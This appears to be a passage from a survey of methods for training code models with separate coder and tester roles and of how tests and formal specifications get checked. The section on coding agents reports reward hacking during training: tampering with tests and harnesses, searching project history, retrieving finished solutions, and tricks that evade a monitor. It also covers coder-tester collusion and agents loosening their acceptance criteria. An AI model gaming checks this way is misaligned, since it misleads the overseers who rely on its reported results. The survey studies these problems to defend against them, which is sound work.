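Code-A1 scores highest at every model size, but by at most one point over training with the fixed tests and 1.5 points over self-play. With the largest model, it leads both by about a third of a point, and a second training run might well give a different order. The differences between the three methods are much smaller than the improvement each one makes to the coder.

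Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-written, but the questions come from KodCode, which its creators call a synthetic dataset, so it is unclear how many of the tests people wrote. The result is still useful to anyone short of tests, because the trained tester did about as well as a ready-made set.

The testers' results are more mixed. The study rates them by accuracy, by *mutation score* (the share of planted faults that the tests detect) and by the product of the two. On the measures that use five samples, Code-A1's testers were more accurate than the self-play testers at every size but detected fewer planted faults (53.1% against 55.6% for the largest model). Code-A1 led on the product by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

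#### What happens without each part

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and retrained the smallest model. The test score below is accuracy multiplied by mutation score, as a percentage:

| Version | Coder's average | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 57.0% | 7.1 |
| Tester can't see the code | 55.0% | 5.6 |
| Tester writes inputs but no expected values | 56.6% | 2.4 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.8% | 7.0 |
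| Self-play, for comparison | 55.9% | 6.8 |

When the tester couldn't see the code, the two separate models did worse than the single self-play model, which also wrote its tests without seeing the code. So Code-A1's advantage seems to come from letting the tester read the code rather than from having two models. The comparison is a little uneven, since self-play ran every solution against every set of tests, while Code-A1 wrote new sets for each solution.

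The balance between validity and difficulty in the tester's reward also mattered. When the reward depended only on validity, the tester settled on trivial tests even though it was a separate model, so separate weights alone don't make a tester strict. When the reward depended only on difficulty, training became unstable and the test score fell to 3.9.

#### The known solution and the missing experiment

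Code-A1 needs a correct solution to every training question. Without one, a tester rewarded for the coder's failures would still have a reason to avoid tests that are too easy, but it could demand wrong answers. Every correct version of the parking function would fail `assert fee(90) == 7`, for example, and training would then favour coders that find some way to return 7.

The known solution also protects against shared misreadings. If both models misread "counted from arrival", the software uses the known solution to change the tester's expected fee for 90 minutes from 3 to 6, and the coder fails the test. In ordinary development, separate authorship has to provide that protection, because an operator who already had a correct `fee` function wouldn't need a coder.

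The study doesn't measure collusion either. Wang and colleagues expected their self-play model to collude if it could see the code, so they had it write tests from the question alone. They report no run in which one model wrote tests with the code in view. Their results therefore don't show how often such a model would write trivial tests, or whether giving each answer its own reward would have been enough to prevent it. Their warning about collusion is plausible, and they support it with earlier work on reward tampering, but the small gap between Code-A1 and self-play is not evidence of collusion.

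### Methods that keep one model

Before Code-A1, *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another way to deal with the conflict. In its method, CURE, one model writes both programs and tests from the same description. The code's reward depends only on tests that come with the training data, so the model can't increase that reward by writing trivial tests.

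The reward for a test depends on how well it separates right programs from wrong ones, as judged by the supplied tests. If every right program passes the new test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any right program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the model has written 16 versions of `fee`, of which ten are right and six are wrong:

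| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(30) == 0` | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| `fee(2880) == 40` | 10 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 4 |
| `fee(90) == 3` | 0 of 10 | 2 of 6 | −2 |

The CURE team warns that a simpler reward, given whenever all the correct programs pass, would encourage tests that let everything through. When they tried it, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward. The badly chosen reward made the tester more lenient, though the effect was moderate and the leniency did not benefit the model's own code.

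The CURE team also used a trained model only as a tester, to provide the rewards for training a larger coder. Over 150 training steps, the coder improved about as much as it did with the supplied tests. The tester's weights were fixed during this stage, so training could not make it more lenient. But the tester had itself learned from supplied tests, so the method still depended on them.

Almost three months later, *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) proposed UTRL, which already had two models with opposed rewards. The tester sees only the task description. Its main reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test, so it is 0.67 when four of six programs fail. The coder's reward is its pass rate on those tests. As in Code-A1, the tests are checked for validity against a known solution.

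UTRL also rewards the tester for writing valid tests. A tester could game this reward by writing one trivial test, which would count as 100% valid, so Lee and colleagues set a minimum number of tests and divide the number of valid tests by that minimum whenever the tester writes fewer than that. With a minimum of ten, a tester that writes only one test, which is valid, scores 0.1. They report that the coder ended up about as good as one trained on the tests in the dataset. Code-A1 kept this basic design but let the tester see the code and added the Mistake Book.

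#### Learning to write correct tests first

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) returns to a single model and lets it read the code it is testing. This is close to what Code-A1's designers considered unsafe. But as in CURE, only the dataset's tests determine the code's reward.

Training has two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward of 1 if the known solution passes it and it isn't copied from the examples in the question. In the second, a wrong program from the model's own recent attempts must also fail the test. Training starts with the easier goal because a weak model almost never writes a test that meets the second stage's conditions, so it would have nothing to learn from. The second stage begins when about 75% of the tests are correct. Stopping after the first stage gives only modest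 gains, since trivial tests can earn the first-stage reward.

Training raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems that the larger of two models solved at the first attempt from 28.6% to 37.0%. When the model wrote 32 programs for each problem and chose one by running its own tests, training raised the share from 43.0% to 48.8%. Xu and colleagues also trained a separate model only to write tests, and it chose among the first model's programs less well than the first model did. They suggest that a better coder makes mistakes that are harder to find, and so trains a better tester, which is an argument for training the two skills together. But the separate tester had trained on different programs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

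The four methods combine the same few ingredients differently:

| Method | Models | Does the tester see the code? | Coder's reward comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | One | No | Supplied tests | Supplied tests |
| UTRL | Two | No | The tester's tests | Known solution |
| Code-A1 | Two | Yes | The tester's tests, new and stored | Known solution |
| Two-stage method | One | Yes | Supplied tests | Supplied tests and known solution |

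Nobody has yet compared one model playing both roles with two separate models under the same rewards. The methods share an outside check that neither role can influence. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that UTRL's adversarial training still relies on reference programs.

### Gaming during the training of coding agents

The tasks in these studies are short programs, and the coder can't open the test files or search the internet. Coding agents have more opportunities to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined how Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo model behaved on repair tasks from real software projects. An automated review flagged several kinds of behaviour that can lead to a pass without proper debugging. A single run could show more than one kind, and a flagged run was not necessarily a cheat.

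| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those that passed | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | Removing the later history |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | Write lock |
| Tampering with the software that runs them | 8.3% | 41.5% | Separate test environment |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | Hidden tests |
| Shaping the repair to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% | Hidden tests |
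| Retrieving a finished solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | Restricted access |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | Restricted access |

Across all runs, 60.0% passed. Runs with tampering passed less often, possibly because the team had already closed some loopholes or because agents tampered more on hard tasks. Agents rarely retrieved a finished solution, but doing so was successful, which makes it more worrying than tampering in training.

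All of this happened even though the agent hadn't written the tests that decided its reward. Those tests came from changes that the projects' developers had made. Separate authorship stopped the coder from writing easy tests for itself, but it doesn't stop the coder from searching the history, tampering, or finding the answer elsewhere. It could reduce fitting to visible tests if the tester kept writing new ones that the coder hadn't seen, as the testers in UTRL and Code-A1 do. The same approach might also reduce repairs shaped to suit a particular evaluator.

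The Qwen Team's remedy was a monitor that reviews the agent's commands, file edits and network access during training, and lowers the reward for suspicious behaviour. The team regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list. These are the averages on three sets of repair tasks:

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, nothing flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
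| Passed, but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Training with the monitor lowered the total pass rate by almost eight points but raised the share of unflagged passes by about 20. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. Towards the end of that model's training, the pass rate stayed high while unflagged passes dropped sharply.

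Part of the fall in flagged runs is to be expected, because the same monitor was used both to train the agent and to measure the result. An agent that had learned a trick missing from the monitor's list would count as clean. The Qwen Team argues that for this reason no fixed check stays reliable as models improve, and that developers have to keep strengthening their checks. Training the tester alongside the coder is one way to keep strengthening the tests, but other controls are still needed to limit the agent's access to files and networks.

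Cheating learned in training can also spread to agents that never had that training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that small open models that had learned to cheat led stronger commercial models to do the same, through shared code, memory and written plans. A verifying agent reduced the number of cheats that reached the final result, though such an agent can also reject honest work. Teams that use a separate tester therefore have some reason to keep the coder's plans and notes out of the tester's context, even if the tester can read or run the code.

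## Who checks the agent that writes the specification and the tests?

When one agent writes the code and another writes the tests, the team has to trust the tester instead of the coder. Planted faults, formal proofs and human approval can each expose some, but not all, of the tester's mistakes.

The tester can fail in three ways. Its tests may be too weak to catch bad code. They may be wrong, in which case good code fails or the coder builds the mistake into the product. Or the tester may have an incentive to reject good code. Mistakes in the specification are worse, because the tester and the coder both work from it.

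### Tests that are too weak

The car park's five tests have a gap. Suppose the coder makes the first hour free instead of the first half hour:

```python
    if minutes < 60:
        return 0
```

If the rest of the function is correct, it still passes all five tests, because none of them covers a stay between 31 and 59 minutes. The operator loses $3 on every such stay.

*TestSuiteBench* measures how often agents leave such gaps. It contains 165 open-source command-line programs with detailed specifications and an average of 74 faulty versions per program. Each faulty version breaks one requirement. An agent has to write a complete test suite from the specification alone, and only tests that the correct program passes count towards the mutation score. In a separate task, the same models wrote programs from the same specifications.

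| Model | Planted faults its tests detected | Share of its tests that were valid | Reference tests its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The models' programs passed 82% of the reference tests on average, so a poor understanding of the specifications can't explain most of the weak results. Letting Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

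The test suites were often too small and missed combinations of inputs. For example, a faulty version of a program that searches files for a pattern ignored the second file it was given. Opus found the fault by testing with two files, but Sol tested with only one and missed it. Other tests checked too little of the output. Opus asked a program for a setup script for a particular command line, but checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so a script for a different command line passed.

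More reasoning effort raised Sol's score from 31.3% to 46.5%. Adding testers helped less. The combined test suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini detected 59% of the faults, compared with 54% for Opus alone.

An agent's tests may miss a smaller share of real bugs than the half these scores suggest, because the benchmark deliberately uses narrow faults. Of these faults, 73% make exactly one reference test fail, and the median program has 679 reference tests. A real bug may break several things at once and be easier to find. The reference tests detect every planted fault by design, so they don't show how well a human tester would do.

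A team can use the same method on its own project. After the coder finishes, another agent plants faults in copies of the program, and the orchestrator sends the tester any copy that passes all the tests. The version with a free first hour would show the tester exactly what the tests miss. Opus planted faults without being told to, but for only 33 of the 165 programs. The tester still has to compare each copy with the specification, because some changes don't affect the program's behaviour, and a "fault" may even correct the original code if that code was wrong.

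### Formal specifications that are too weak

A specification written in formal logic seems to avoid the problem of missing tests. A program called a *verifier* tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. But the proof covers only what the specification requires. This sorting program is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
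  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is a *postcondition*, a statement about the output. It requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one. An empty list satisfies this, so the verifier accepts a program that throws away its input. Requiring the right length wouldn't be enough, because the program could return a list of zeros. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

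```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, looked for weak specifications in 3,910 small Dafny programs from two collections that language models had written. They call a specification weak if two programs can satisfy it yet give different outputs for the same permitted input. To prove that a specification is weak, their tool changes the original program, checks that the new version passes the verifier, and finds an input for which the two versions give different outputs.

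One program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so when the tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, the verifier accepted it. The original program returns 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1.

In one collection, a model had been asked to write strong specifications, but 252 (70.2%) of the 359 from files with a single program were weak. In the other collection, 19 of the 185 specifications that people had judged strong were weak.

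The 70.2% figure may not apply to model-written specifications in general, because Silva and colleagues kept only programs that passed the verifier, and a specification that requires little is easier to satisfy. Some tasks also have several correct answers, so their specifications should allow more than one output, but the ladder problem has only one correct answer.

People also write weak specifications for larger systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification didn't require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers switched off the protection against repeated requests, and the system still passed verification.

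The tool can also use Dafny to prove that a specification is strong, by showing that any two permitted outputs for the same input must be equal. But that output may still not be what the user wants. For example, a parking specification that counts from the end of the free half hour allows exactly one fee for every stay, but many of those fees are wrong.

#### Checking a formal specification with examples

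In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They ran the specifications on the contests' official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. A good specification should accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject everything else.

GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded on 77% of the problems when only the first half of that requirement counted, but on only 58% when its specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. The success rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 82% to 78%. Newer models have since replaced both.

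As in TestSuiteBench, writing the program was easier than stating what it should do. Agarwal and colleagues found that Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. Codex also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be faulty.

Ordinary tests can therefore help check a formal specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that test assertions consistently exposed weak postconditions, even when the code had passed the verifier. This works because Dafny uses only a program's specification to check calls to it. If the specification of `fee` requires only that the fee isn't negative, Dafny can't prove that `fee(90) == 6`, even if the code returns 6. The car park operator could catch many weak specifications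 by working out a few fees by hand.

### Tests that are wrong

Most of the tests in TestSuiteBench were valid, but even in Opus's suites, about 4% failed on the correct program or gave inconsistent results. At that rate, a suite of 500 tests would have about 20 bad ones. A team can't find them this way unless it already has a correct program to run the tests on.

If the tests contain a mistake, a cooperative coding agent may build it into the product. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool for having agents rebuild existing web applications. In two cases, with different applications and models of different strength, the tests reflected how someone had measured the original application instead of what it should do. The agents followed the tests and built the measurement error into the new version.

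Something similar could happen if the car park operator replaced an old website. Suppose a script records the fees that the old site displays, to use as the expected results in tests, but reads the page too early and stores "Calculating..." instead. A coder that follows the tests would build a site that always shows this word instead of a price. Locking the tests would preserve the mistake, and hidden tests made from the same recording would contain it too.

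Fawcett's two cases show that this can happen, but not how often. He has since replaced the report with a revised paper and withdrawn several of its claims. For example, he had claimed that the tool enforced a rule with a hook, but the script crashed every time it ran and didn't block anything. He has not withdrawn the two cases of measurement errors.

The tests may be unable to cover some requirements. Fawcett's tests checked the text on a page and compared still images, so they couldn't detect a missing animation, whichever model did the work.

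### Proving that a test contradicts the description

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, look for wrong tests before the coder starts. Their method uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In one example, Django, a toolkit for building websites, is supposed to display years with four digits, so year 1 should appear as `0001`. Someone has changed the test to expect `001`. SpecGuard proceeds as follows:

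1. The first agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes a specification in Lean that can run as a program. Here, it adds zeros to a year until it has four digits.
2. The second agent translates the tests into Lean, without correcting them. It records that year 1 should produce `001`.
3. The third agent, the certifier, writes a *connector*, which gives each test's input to the specification and compares the output with the test's expected value.
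4. An ordinary program puts the three parts together and asks Lean to prove that at least one test contradicts the specification. Lean calculates `0001`, compares it with `001` and confirms the contradiction.

Any program that behaves as the specification says must fail that test, so the coder could only pass it by departing from the specification.

If the connector can't relate a test to the specification, the result is inconclusive. In one task, the description was about stacking empty matrices but the altered test was about matrix multiplication, so the agents couldn't tell from the description whether the test was right.

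Biyani and Dvijotham tried the method on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests, and then on the original versions to count false alarms. They compared it with a simpler approach in which GPT-5.6 Sol examined each task five times and gave a majority verdict.

| Method and model | Conflicts detected | Detected with a proof | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms on original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
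| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Majority verdict, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | None | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

With the same model, SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the majority verdict and raised more false alarms. But it rarely clears a bad task, because it calls many of the difficult ones inconclusive. If a team using Sol also stopped every inconclusive task, it would catch about 92% of the altered tasks but hold up about 24% of the original ones.

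False alarms matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At Sol's rates, SpecGuard would detect about 29 of them and raise 57 false alarms. The majority verdict would detect 30 and raise 22 false alarms. But SpecGuard gives the developer a specific test and an expected result, and it cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the majority verdict.

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from recent projects on GitHub. SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with a proof. It wrongly cleared one, and the other twelve were inconclusive.

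#### When the derived specification is wrong

Lean proves only that the formal specification and the formal tests disagree. If the first agent misunderstood the description, SpecGuard can "prove" that a correct test is wrong. The developer then has to compare the formal specification with the original description, which requires someone who can read Lean.

An expert checked 60 of the proofs, all from tasks with a real conflict, and judged 52 faithful to the task, two too weak and six spurious. In one case, the description required an image to save successfully, and the altered test expected an error. SpecGuard correctly reported a conflict, but the connector did not take into account what the test expected, so the proof would have been the same for any test.

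The connector was also the most common source of missed conflicts. Of 99 wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification, 8% from the translated tests and none from Lean's proof checking.

SpecGuard also can't detect a misreading that the specification and the test share, which is a real possibility because the same model plays all three roles. The experiment is little evidence about this risk, because its errors came from deliberately altered tests, not from a tester misreading the description.

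### A tester that gains by rejecting good code

A tester whose only goal is to make code fail can write this:

```python
assert False
```

A tester that is rewarded whenever code fails can succeed by writing tests that no program could pass. In ordinary use the tester isn't rewarded for failures, but an instruction such as "keep going until you find ten bugs" could have a similar effect. Code-A1 prevents such tests during training by checking each one against a known solution, which a development team doesn't have.

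One developer has proposed replacing the known solution with a rule from the party game Dixit, in which a player who gives a clue to a picture scores only if some, but not all, of the other players guess the picture. In the proposed scheme, several coders write separate programs from the same specification, and a tester's work counts only if most of the programs pass the test and at least one fails.

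With five coders, the car park might produce these results:

| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `assert False` | 0 of 5 | Too hard |
| `fee(30) == 0` | 5 of 5 | Too easy |
| `fee(2880) == 40` | 4 of 5 | Accepted |
| `fee(90) == 3` | 1 of 5 | Too hard |

The coders and testers work from the same specification but never see each other's work. The hope is that a test and most of the programs will agree only if both interpret the specification correctly. Each agent works alone and isn't told about the others. An ordinary program runs the tests, and the only feedback it gives a tester is that its test was too easy or too hard.

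After the program accepts a test, every coder must revise its code until the code passes. The coders learn the numbers of the tests they fail, but not what the tests contain. If a tester's tests are repeatedly too hard, the program sets that tester aside and tries its tests again later, when the coders may have improved. The program runs each test about 20 times and counts any failure as a fail, so that a tester can't score with a test that passes at random. The work ends when no tester can find another acceptable test or a coder gets stuck, and a person then examines the result.

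The scheme depends on most of the coders being right. Suppose three of the five misread "counted from arrival". Their three programs pass the wrong test `fee(90) == 3` and the other two fail it, so the scheme accepts the test. The two correct coders then have to make their functions wrong to pass it, and the correct test `fee(90) == 6` counts as too hard.

If each coder independently had a 10% chance of misreading the rule, the chance of a majority misreading it would be less than 1%. But coding agents often fail on the same inputs, so the real figure is probably higher. Using different models as coders might help, but running all of them would cost more.

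The scheme is untested. Its developer was implementing it but had no results, and described the retry limits and the majority size as guesses. An experiment would need to check the accepted tests against known solutions, because it is unclear whether agreement among the agents shows that the tests are correct.

### What human approval can catch, and what it costs

The operator knows what the car park should charge, while the agents have only the text they receive. This lets the operator catch a misreading that all the agents share, or a requirement an agent invented, such as a charge for lost tickets. Human approval is also the main protection against a specification that is precise but wrong. SpecGuard can't catch that kind of error, because it assumes the task description is correct.

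People are worse at noticing what is missing. The annotators who approved 19 weak specifications were judging small, single programs. At HireNimbus, the specification for the payment feature left out deposits paid outside the system, and the wrong bills were not caught.

Approval also takes time. The median specification in TestSuiteBench has about 5,600 words, so a person reading 200 words a minute would need almost half an hour to read it once. Reading 679 tests at half a minute each would take more than five hours.

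A shorter specification is quicker for a person to review, but it can give the tester too little detail and lead to much worse tests. When TestSuiteBench replaced its own specifications with the developers' documentation for 30 of the programs, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

One way to limit the work is to ask a person to review only important changes. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a system that sorts every change to a specification by what it could break. A person must approve the removal of any function that other parts of the program use. They must also approve any change to a rule that those parts depend on, because the software can't determine whether new wording makes the rule stricter or looser. The agents can keep working, but the system won't mark the affected parts as verified until a person accepts the change.

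During an agent's run, the system automatically accepts less serious changes that pass its checks and lists them for the person to read later. These include changes to the acceptance criteria, which state what a part must do to count as finished. A team worried about gaming should require a person's approval for these changes too, since an agent could loosen the criteria to pass.

Grabowski's system can also let a model make some of these decisions, including in an unsupervised mode where a person reviews them only after the run. This avoids interrupting people, but other work may already depend on a bad decision by the time someone reviews it. Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications, so there is reason to be careful about which decisions to leave to a model.

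The other way to reduce the work is to ask the operator easier questions. Planted faults and tools like DafnyCert produce specific cases that the current tests or specification would allow. An operator who reads five tests may not notice that none of them covers a 45-minute stay, but can immediately say whether a 45-minute stay should be free.
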